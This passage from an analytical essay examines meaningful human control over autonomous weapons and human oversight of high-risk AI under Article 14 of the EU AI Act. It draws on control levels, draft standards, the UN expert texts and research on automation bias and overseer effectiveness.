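2. Analysts locate the depot, establish that the enemy uses it and check it against a list of protected sites.
3. Planners choose a bomb, a fuse and an angle of attack, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves the strike and assigns an aircraft.
5. The crew plans the flight and drops the bomb.
6. Analysts assess the damage and advise whether to attack again.

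Before an aircrew takes off, other people have already chosen the target, the bomb and the aiming point. If the bomb steers by satellite and the weather is bad, the crew may never see the target. Someone who looked only at the cockpit would find little human control, even though nobody calls such a strike autonomous.

Mistakes can also happen well before the crew is involved. In May 1999, a US bomber aiming for a Yugoslav arms agency hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that his officers had misidentified the arms agency's location, and that the databases for catching such errors did not have the embassy's current address. The bombs hit where the crew aimed them, and the crew had taken the positive action that Article 36 asks for. A button to abort the attack would not have helped, because the crew had no reason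 to press it. To prevent a repeat, an engineer would work on the second phase, for example by requiring two independent sources for every location.

However, a long process does not guarantee much control. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used an AI chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. One team checking those targets one at a time would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, but the number of phases alone does not show how carefully anyone checked. The process also offers less protection when nobody knows the target beforehand. A weapon that searches for its own targets does part of the second phase itself, after the analysts and the commander have finished.

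### Too permissive or too restrictive

The Dutch government has treated human control at the planning stage as enough, an approach known as the "wider loop". In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini consider this too permissive. They point out that it may work for a depot that analysts have already mapped, but it puts no restraint on a weapon after launch, when civilians may walk into the area.

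The opposite formula, which allows weapons no autonomy, is too restrictive. It would ban the US Navy's Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming missiles or shells. No one has challenged their autonomy in international talks. A compromise would let any weapon fire if a person supervises it and can veto its choices. But as offensive weapons get faster, the supervisor may not have time to intervene. People also tend to trust machines too much, especially when their only job is to override decisions the machine has already made.

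Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore give up on a single formula and propose if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Relevant facts include whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether its targets have people in them, whether civilians or friendly forces are nearby, and whether it learns, loiters or operates in a swarm. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

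| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses one |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can veto |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks within limits that people set beforehand |

At L1 and L2, people do not let the weapon choose its target ("denied autonomy"). L4 is "supervised autonomy". L5 is "boxed autonomy", because the only control left is the limits on time, space and mission that people set before launch. Every weapon would need L1 or L2 by default, but states could agree to allow L3 or L4 for particular weapons and uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject L5 unless the limits are so tight that the operator effectively chooses the target.

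To decide which exceptions are acceptable, they ask whether a person can still stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, bear criminal responsibility if the attack is unlawful, and make the decisions about people's lives. Although the rules are specific, these reasons for them apply to all weapons.

The British Brimstone missile shows how such a rule can change a design. An early version could only search for targets by itself, inside a "kill box". This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. But the level of control does not depend only on the hardware. If an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as L1, because the operator chose those tanks.

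### A gun at sea and a drone over a town

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres per second and the ship's gun can hit it from 1,500 metres away. The crew then has 1,500 ÷ 300 = 5 seconds to stop it. At 900 metres per second, it has less than two. A sailor could hardly approve each shot in that time, especially against several missiles at once, so requiring L3 could easily result in the ship being sunk. The gun is defensive, its targets carry no people, and the open sea is a fairly simple setting, so the rules allow L4.

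But the sailor's veto has to fit into the same five seconds. The captain exercises most of the real control earlier, by deciding to switch the gun to automatic, so the arrangement is closer to L5 than its label suggests. In 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoy chaff from the battleship USS Missouri and hit the Missouri. A useful requirement would be that the gun shall not fire toward a friendly ship within range.

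The exception is also limited to guns that fire at uninhabited objects. If the gun can also shoot at aircraft, somebody has to approve those shots. Its designers might require approval for any target slower than a missile, but a fast jet can match the speed of a slow missile, so they would need another way to tell them apart. The if-then rule reveals this problem, which designers would probably have missed if told only that "a person must be able to intervene."

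A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without further human involvement. Over a town, the "if" part gives the opposite result on nearly every point: the munition attacks, nobody has chosen the target beforehand, civilians are present and the weapon loiters. The default applies, so a person has to choose the target.

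The time in the air matters because of what the commander can know. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on an account by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if two conditions hold:

- if she gave a certain order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in those situations.

She may be able to say this with some confidence about a strike on a radar in an empty field. But in a town, the enemy could move the radar next to a hospital in the eighth hour, and the situation would no longer resemble the one in which she gave the order.

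So the munition needs a camera and a data link, and it must not attack if the link fails. An enemy who can jam the link can therefore stop the attack. A common compromise is for a person to choose the target and let the drone fly the last stretch alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept weapons that lock on to a target a person has selected. But at 50 metres per second, the last 500 metres take ten seconds, long enough for a child to come round the corner, so somebody still has to decide how long the last stretch may be.

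Over the open sea, the same munition could hunt for warships at L3. A single formula would have to be too strict for the sea or too lax for the town, which is the best evidence for rules that depend on use. Such rules are still vague, because they allow less control in "structured" settings such as deserts and the high seas, where there are also herders and fishing boats. Each exception also needs international agreement, and the UN weapons talks work by consensus, so one country could block any of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept this, because the stricter default would then apply.

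### Something reusable

Other researchers have looked for concepts that are general enough to reuse but closer to operations than tracking and tracing. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Jonathan Kwik divides control into five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. A commander using the loitering munition would have to know that it cannot recognise a hospital (awareness). She would choose its warhead and settings to suit the target (weaponeering), and perhaps limit it to one square kilometre and 20 minutes (context control). She could then estimate what it would hit (prediction) and answer for the result (accountability). If she cannot make a reasonable prediction, she has to tighten the limits or use another weapon.

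Kwik's elements are in a sense a single formula, but its result depends on the attack. They would allow a gun at sea and forbid a nine-hour search over a town without a separate rule for either. They are less specific about how good a prediction has to be, whereas an if-then rule at least specifies who must approve the target.

Steven Umbrello thinks the military and engineering accounts describe two levels of abstraction, and that a weapon needs control at both. His *Coupling Levels of Abstraction in Understanding Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* (2021) combines an operational level, where planning and command limit what a weapon is for, with a design level, where engineers apply tracking and tracing. He concludes that even "full" autonomy need not be a problem if both levels are sound, because a weapon never acts outside somebody's plan. That seems too optimistic for the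 munition over the town, where the plan may be hours out of date. But the two levels do explain why a missile can be out of control when either its design or the planning of the strike is bad, even if the other is good.

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues offer engineers team design patterns, which are easier to build from. These are reusable sketches of how people and machines divide their work and when that division changes. Each pattern comes with a list of its requirements, advantages and drawbacks.

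In one pattern of this type, a machine does the routine work while a person stands by. When the machine detects a decision that matters morally, it alerts the person and explains the situation. The person decides, the machine carries out the decision, and both return to their earlier roles. For example, if a robot searching for wounded soldiers found two but had medical supplies for only one, it would stop and ask which soldier should get them.

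The pattern requires a machine that can recognise such a decision early enough for the person to understand what is at stake. It lets one person look after several robots, but a person with little to do may lose track of events, and the machine may fail to recognise that a decision matters. A designer can compare these requirements with the intended use and see that the pattern might suit a search for casualties but not a ship's gun, which has no time for a handover. It may suit the munition over the town only if the machine can reliably recognise a hospital, and it is doubtful that it can.

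### Certification in place of control

Mary Cummings, the former fighter pilot who pointed out two readings of meaningful human control in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that an operator's control makes attacks safer, since people under pressure react slowly and misidentify targets. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. People would still decide which targets are legitimate, but rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon can find and identify them at least as well as a person could. The people who plan and carry out attacks would need certification too.

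This is much closer to how engineers normally work, because a tester can measure an error rate. But to be 95 percent confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without an error, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is just under 0.05. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy has every reason to create different ones.

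Amoroso and Tamburrini give another reason not to rely on average performance. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still make some that no soldier would. Researchers have found image-recognition programs that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person glancing at the picture could have corrected these mistakes.

Calvert, whose nine principles distinguish proximal from distal control, replies to Cummings that certification is a form of distal control. The people who write the tests and set the pass marks decide what the weapon may do, though they are nowhere near it when it fires. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement to whether distal control can be enough. For the ship's gun it nearly has to be, because nobody on board can do much in five seconds. But when a weapon is over the town, a certifier cannot know who is standing next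 to the radar that day, so someone closer has to look.

### "Judgment" or "control"

Governments have mostly chosen wording that leaves such differences open. In 2018, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council accepted that people must stay involved to some extent. China said that "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" were "rather general" and needed clarification.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained its objection to "control" in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks. It argued that an operator might control every part of a weapon but approve its suggestions by reflex, and so exercise hardly any judgment. A commander, on the other hand, might exercise a good deal of judgment by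 choosing a guided weapon that needs no steering and hits more accurately. Article 36 makes the first point in its own argument against button-pressing. The second point overlooks that a commander who used good judgment in choosing a weapon may have no means of stopping it an hour later.

"Appropriate" is on INCOSE's list of words to avoid, but the directive contains more specific rules. Its 2012 version let weapons fire under supervision to defend crewed sites and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. Unsupervised weapons could select targets only if they used non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The 2023 version requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further instructions. An engineer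 can test this once the commander has entered the limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought the 2012 rules would do much to enforce meaningful human control if used as a standard for national weapons reviews, but they objected that senior officials could waive the rules.

The directive may soon change. Yu reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update its policy within 90 days, but that it had not released a new version by late September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

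At the UN, a group of government experts has been working on a text that combines both words. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists five measures by which states should ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations;
- effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
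- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The second measure is the most useful to a designer because it names four settings that a weapon could have and lets the commander choose their values for each attack. A ship's gun and a loitering munition could both have these settings, with very different values. The fourth is much weaker than it looks, because its "and/or" means that a munition nobody can call back would comply if it destroyed itself after nine hours.

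By July 2026 the text had lost some of its detail. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the remaining measures but wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restore a rule limiting other targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects that are military targets only because of their current use, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may be an ordinary bus by the afternoon. Engineers could also build this restriction fairly directly, because they can train a weapon to recognise a tank by its shape, while the shape of a bus doesn't show what it is being used for.

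The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the account Yu relays, US and Russian diplomats had several clauses removed in the last 15 hours of negotiation. These would have required weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, users to consider ethics, and a person to review AI-selected targets before an attack. The clauses resembled parts of the Pentagon's own directive, which suggests that the US objected less to their content than to an international rule it could not waive.

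Even the description of what the rules cover is disputed. The adopted text describes a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and the closest weapon fires. The combination may change from one attack to the next, so engineers who build a sensor may not know beforehand whether it will be part of an autonomous weapon.

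The United States, Russia and other countries oppose a new treaty, arguing that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to US and Russian opposition.

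## Can one law or standard specify human oversight for every sector?

Governments have only just agreed to draft international rules for autonomous weapons, but the European Union has already adopted a rule on human oversight for much of civilian life. Article 14 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems but will not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. These systems are either used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, or belong to products that need safety approval under EU law, such as insulin pumps. Aircraft and cars have their own rules.

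The Act divides the work between a provider (usually the company that developed the system) and a deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or an employer).

### Article 14, clause by clause

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI agency, reproduces Article 14 in a guide for companies. Each clause contains something that an engineer could test and something that somebody else has to decide first:

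| Clause | What it requires | What an engineer could test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, with the help of "appropriate" interface tools | Whether the interface shows what the system is doing | How good the oversight has to be |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Whether each risk on the provider's list has a measure against it | Which misuse is "reasonably foreseeable", and how small a risk is small enough |
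| 14(3) | Measures match the risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | Whether each measure exists and has an owner | What counts as "commensurate" |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | How many planted faults they find | The pass mark |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | How often they accept a planted error | Whether awareness is enough if they still accept it |
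| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Whether they explain sample outputs correctly | Which outputs, and how many |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether each function works | Whether their employer lets them use it |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system, which halts in a "safe state" | Whether it stops, and how fast | Which state is safe |
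| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, nobody acts on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it | Whether the software blocks action until both have confirmed | What competence they need |

Most of the open questions are about degree. INCOSE advises engineers to keep the words "appropriate" and "effective" out of requirements, but Article 14 relies on both. Paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that its system does not need a stop button. The article includes no test for deciding whether the provider is right.

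"Halt in a safe state" is a useful instruction to engineers in different sectors, but the right design for the stop button depends heavily on the product. If a patient's blood sugar is falling, an insulin pump that stops completely may save them. If it stays off for long, the lack of insulin can cause ketoacidosis, which can also kill. The safe state is therefore probably the pump's manual mode, in which the program stops adjusting the dose but the patient still gets insulin. A program that looks for bleeding in brain scans can simply switch off, because a radiologist can read the scan without it.

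The override in 14(4)(d) has a different problem. A tester can check that it works, but not whether a workplace lets people use it. The EDPS describes a program that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to change a category. The software would have passed a test of its override function, even though some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from their superiors.

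Paragraph 5 is the most precise part of the article and contains its only number, but it is also by far the narrowest part. It covers only systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Even here, "separately" could mean two things. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which a second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. The parallel check better protects against one reviewer influencing the other and is arguably the more natural reading. The law also lets police, migration, border and asylum authorities, probably the main users of such systems, skip the second check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

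### How a standard fills in the law

EU product law often leaves technical details to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that covers particular legal requirements. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", as the catalogue page for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* explains. Authorities presume that the product meets those requirements unless somebody shows that it does not. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then show compliance another way. For most companies, the standard will probably determine what "effectively" means in practice.

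The draft standard for Article 14 is called prEN 18229-3. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body, is a good deal closer to engineering than Article 14 is. The main topics are:

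- **Risks and time**: risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overload and conflict.
- **Kinds of oversight**: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring.
- **Measures left to the deployer**: when the provider may leave a measure to the deployer, and limits on the remaining risk.
- **Human factors**: awareness of automation bias, testing for it, help with interpreting outputs, and training material.
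- **Controls**: separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state.
- **Biometric identification**: technical means of preventing unreviewed matches, and ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

Several of these topics correspond to gaps in the law. The reaction timeframe concerns whether a person has enough time to act before harm occurs, which Article 14 never mentions. Infeasible intervention covers cases such as a dose that the pump delivers while the patient is asleep. "Reverse" deserves its own requirement because some outputs, such as a dose of insulin, can't be taken back, while an employer can easily put a rejected applicant back on the list.

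A standard for every sector can hardly set one reaction time, however. A patient with falling blood sugar may have a few minutes, while a hiring manager may have a week before the next round of interviews. The standard can instead require each provider to work out a time for its own product, write it down and test it. An assessor could then see the provider's reasoning and challenge it. But two pump makers could follow the same procedure and arrive at different times, and the assessor would need medical knowledge to decide whether both were acceptable. A general standard can therefore specify how to set requirements more easily than it can specify the requirements themselves.

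The committee has changed how it divides the subject. An earlier draft combined logging, transparency and human oversight, and paired general requirements with a method for adapting them to particular domains, according to *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025) from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). In March 2026, Part 3 still covered both transparency and oversight, as ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records. By summer, it covered only oversight. A separate international draft, listed in DIN's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on the same subject.

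The public could comment on prEN 18229-3 in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so nobody can yet use it to claim a presumption of conformity. The committee still has to deal with the comments and agree on a final text, and the Commission then has to cite it.

This gives a committee of specialists considerable influence over partly political questions, such as how much risk a provider may leave for the deployer to handle. The draft was public, but DIN charged at least 105.20 euros for a copy. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

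### Why the rules are late

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to cover the listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026, and AI in products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed tying the dates to when standards or other support became available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) explains, so the rules will apply even if prEN 18229-3 is not ready.

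The missing standards were one reason for the delay. Most of the evidence suggests that they were late because the procedure is slow, though we would also expect a standard to be late if the general rule on oversight were too vague to specify.

First, other parts of the system were late too. The regulation also cites delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for assessing products as a cause. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The vagueness of "effective oversight" cannot have caused these delays.

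Second, European standards on any subject take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to reduce this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its main high-risk rules were to apply two years later. Work on the standards had started earlier, but the timetable was still very tight.

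Third, the draft on logging was also late. It was due on 12 February 2025 but went out for comment only on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months later. Logging is much easier to specify than oversight, since programmers have kept logs for decades, so its delay is some evidence that procedure was to blame. The evidence isn't strong, because logging and oversight began in the same draft, and disagreements about oversight could have held up logging.

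However, lawmakers seem to have doubted that one set of rules should apply directly to every product. The same regulation moves AI in machinery out of the general system and into machinery law, citing the "specific nature" of the sector. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where Article 14 and some other requirements can be limited for high-risk products because sector law already protects people at least as well.

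Their stated reason was overlap between laws, though, and they kept the general requirements as the source. The Commission has to write machinery rules that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act and protect people to a consistent level. This resembles EASA's approach to aviation. The general rule partly shapes the specific one, but an engineer building a machine would mostly read the specific one.

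Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes mostly gave Brussels more time. If the Act's demands are excessive, a finished standard would only state them more clearly. But objecting to how much the law requires is different from saying that nobody can specify it. The delay is therefore fairly weak evidence against general rules. A better test will be whether companies in different sectors can use the finished standard without each writing another one.

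### What engineers can use now

AESIA's guide came out of a Spanish pilot project in which companies worked with regulators on complying with the Act. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the standards develop. For each clause of Article 14, the guide recommends measures and lists the documents that the provider and deployer should produce.

Its most concrete idea is a "forced error" mode. During tests, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer records whether the overseers notice. In AESIA's example, an insulin system reads abnormal blood values and proposes an unsuitable dose. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. A company can then count missed errors to check whether it is meeting its duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, although it still has to choose how many errors the doctor may miss.

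AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because they could cause real harm in live use. The EDPS recommends a similar technique for live operation. Airport scanners can insert a picture of a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tell the screener whether they caught it. Both recommendations are reasonable for their own examples, because a fictional weapon delays a bag for a moment, while a fictional dose might reach a patient. A rule that required or banned live tests in every sector would be wrong for one of these cases.

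Two careful readings of the same duty can differ widely. AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems. Under its advice on the pump, a doctor would therefore validate or adjust each dose before the patient receives it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also works through automated insulin delivery, but there the pump adjusts the background dose by itself, even while the patient sleeps. The patient is the main overseer, and clinicians review the data about every three months.

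The first device would need a doctor on call day and night, and the second would need a very reliable alarm. The difference comes partly from the examples. AESIA seems to have imagined a slower device that the patient refills after each approval, and it warns readers not to treat its examples as specifications. Still, a company whose pump makes 288 adjustments a day could follow the guide's general advice and build a product that nobody could use.

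The EDPS avoids this mistake. It writes that there is "no one-size-fits-all model for human oversight" and offers a range of methods with their drawbacks. One is sampling, in which people review only some of the decisions. This can work for a welfare office that makes thousands of decisions, especially if reviewers see more of the cases in which the program is unsure. But a sample usually reveals an error after the decision has taken effect, and people outside the sample may never learn that the program got their case wrong. Sampling would therefore be a poor way to protect a patient from a wrong dose tonight, though a clinic could use it to look for patterns across many patients.

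The EDPS also wants outside auditors to check working conditions that a software test would miss, such as whether overseers have enough time and whether their managers welcome disagreement. Those checks apply to almost any workplace, but the amount of time overseers need varies.

### Filling in a template for brain scans

Gaube and colleagues, 20 researchers in fields from computer science to law, offer something between a general rule and a finished design. Most of them met at a seminar in Germany in 2025. They measure how effective human oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

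Their template first describes the task, the AI system, its users and their organisation. It then describes the oversight, which can happen in real time, across many cases ("systemic") or through checks on legal and contractual duties ("compliance"). It covers how people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene in each kind of oversight.

One of their examples is a program that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding and flags suspicious ones for a radiologist. Part of the completed template looks like this:

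| | Real time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseers** | The radiologist reading the scan | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Regulators and compliance officers |
| **Monitor** | The program's flags, the scan and the patient's history | Alert rates, overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly | Audits and reports of serious incidents |
| **Assess risk** | Could this output harm this patient? | Is the program getting worse, or failing a particular group? | Does its use break the law or the terms of its approval? |
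| **Decide** | Mainly by professional judgement | Through a safety board or similar process | Through formal legal procedures |
| **Intervene** | Override the program, seek a second opinion or alert the stroke team | Retrain the program, change the interface or suspend its use | Demand changes, or restrict or withdraw approval |

The template also includes a question about how the oversight technology could fail. For example, a scan may never reach the server that runs the program. The radiologist would then see no flag, which could look the same as a clean result. An engineer can turn this into a requirement that the display distinguish "no bleeding found" from "scan not analysed", and a tester can check it by disconnecting the server. A team could think of this requirement without the template, but could easily miss it if they only asked whether "a radiologist can override the program".

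Other entries need more work before they can guide a design. "Weekly or monthly", for example, covers two rather different safeguards. Suppose a hospital sees 20 patients with bleeding each week and the program normally misses 5 percent of them, or one a week. An update then doubles the rate to two a week. Even without the update, the program would miss two or more patients in about a quarter of weeks, so an alarm set at two misses a week would often be false. Over four weeks, the doubled rate produces about eight misses, and the normal rate would produce eight or more only about one time in 20. This hospital would do better to look at a month of data, while a much larger one could find the same problem within a week. The template includes the question of how often to check, but the answer depends on the number of patients and how many misses the hospital can tolerate.

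Gaube and colleagues completed the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that in every case it helped them clarify who was responsible for what and what support the overseers needed.

The clearest finding came from the hiring example, where writing down the roles and decision thresholds showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In the completed template, a technician watches the program's overall performance and compliance officers assess fairness. Either can stop the program at their own discretion. If the program starts to score non-native speakers lower because it transcribes their answers badly, the technician could wait for a ruling on fairness while the compliance officers wait for a technical report. A company could fix this by naming one person who must stop the program when the difference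 in scores passes a limit, though it would still have to choose that limit.

The other examples show that the template has to be adapted to the work. An air traffic controller oversees the program by accepting or rejecting its suggestions all day, so doing the task and overseeing it are hard to separate. With the insulin pump, the patient is both the user and the main overseer, and a parent or school nurse may take over. This example also leaves out compliance oversight. Gaube and colleagues allow such omissions and deliberately kept the differences between the four examples. This makes the template easy to adapt, but a company could also leave a difficult part blank and still say it had used the template.

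Co-authors with expertise in each domain filled in the template for four very different domains, which is better evidence for a general method than a single worked example. But they were testing only whether the template was feasible and useful. They did not give it to outside teams, compare the results with those of experts who worked without it, or test whether it reduced harm, although they define effective oversight by whether it does. Researchers could start by comparing missed haemorrhages in hospitals that use the template with those in similar hospitals that do not. The result would also depend on whether the radiologists catch the program's errors, which no template can guarantee.

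## Do people deliver the control that a design gives them?

A radiologist who can override a program still has to notice when it is wrong. Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before anyone wrote rules for AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder instead of removing it.

Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator still has to handle whatever the designers could not automate, including faults that nobody foresaw, but gets less practice at it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching a machine may lose this skill, and then have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

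People who have to take over from automation also lack a feel for the current situation. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to see what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds can't do that, as drivers in automated cars have also found.

Bainbridge called the job of monitoring an automated system "very boring but very responsible". Experiments on attention had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good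 way to judge those decisions.

She still saw a role for operators, which depended on how quickly a fault develops. A person with several minutes to spare can work out what is happening and shut the process down, but a fault that develops in seconds needs an automatic response. She thought that if no automatic response is reliable enough, nobody should build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable. She advised having operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because it can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 did two years later.

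Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending on training.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed four conditions that an overseer has to meet to reduce risks:

- **Causal power**: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who checks university applications may only need to be able to disregard the program's ranking. A broken stop button gives no causal power.
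- **Epistemic access**: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control**: the overseer can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions**: the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

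The conditions help separate failures that need different remedies. The Boeing 737 MAX pilots had causal power over MCAS but lacked epistemic access to it, so another cutout switch would not have helped. Uber's test operator could see the road and brake, but her main problem was keeping her attention on the road.

A measure can also support one condition while undermining another. An overseer who has to justify each override may think harder about it. But if overriding an output requires a report and accepting it doesn't, the overseer may let a doubtful output through.

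According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. On this account, a display that hides what the system is doing weakens oversight and makes the overseer less responsible, so a bad design can create a responsibility gap even with a person on duty. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed. Compared with people who had a choice, they felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, and others might still fairly blame them.

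The definitions use the vague terms "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness on the grounds that a robot and an admissions program need different amounts of each condition, but they don't say how much is enough. The conditions are therefore not much more precise than Article 14's "effectively", though researchers can at least test them one at a time.

### Correcting errors and adding them

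Overseers can also make a system worse by overriding correct outputs. Signal detection theory describes how well people pick out a signal, such as a ship on a radar screen, from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses the theory to analyse oversight, treating wrong outputs as the signal.

Suppose a program produces 10,000 outputs and 200 of them are wrong. An overseer corrects 70 percent of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides 5 percent of the right ones:

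| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong output (200)** | 140 corrections | 60 remaining errors |
| **Right output (9,800)** | 490 new errors | 9,310 right outputs |

The number of errors rises from 200 to 60 + 490 = 550, even though the overseer catches most of the program's mistakes. Oversight reduces the total only if

rate of wrongful overrides < share of errors caught × (wrong outputs ÷ right outputs)

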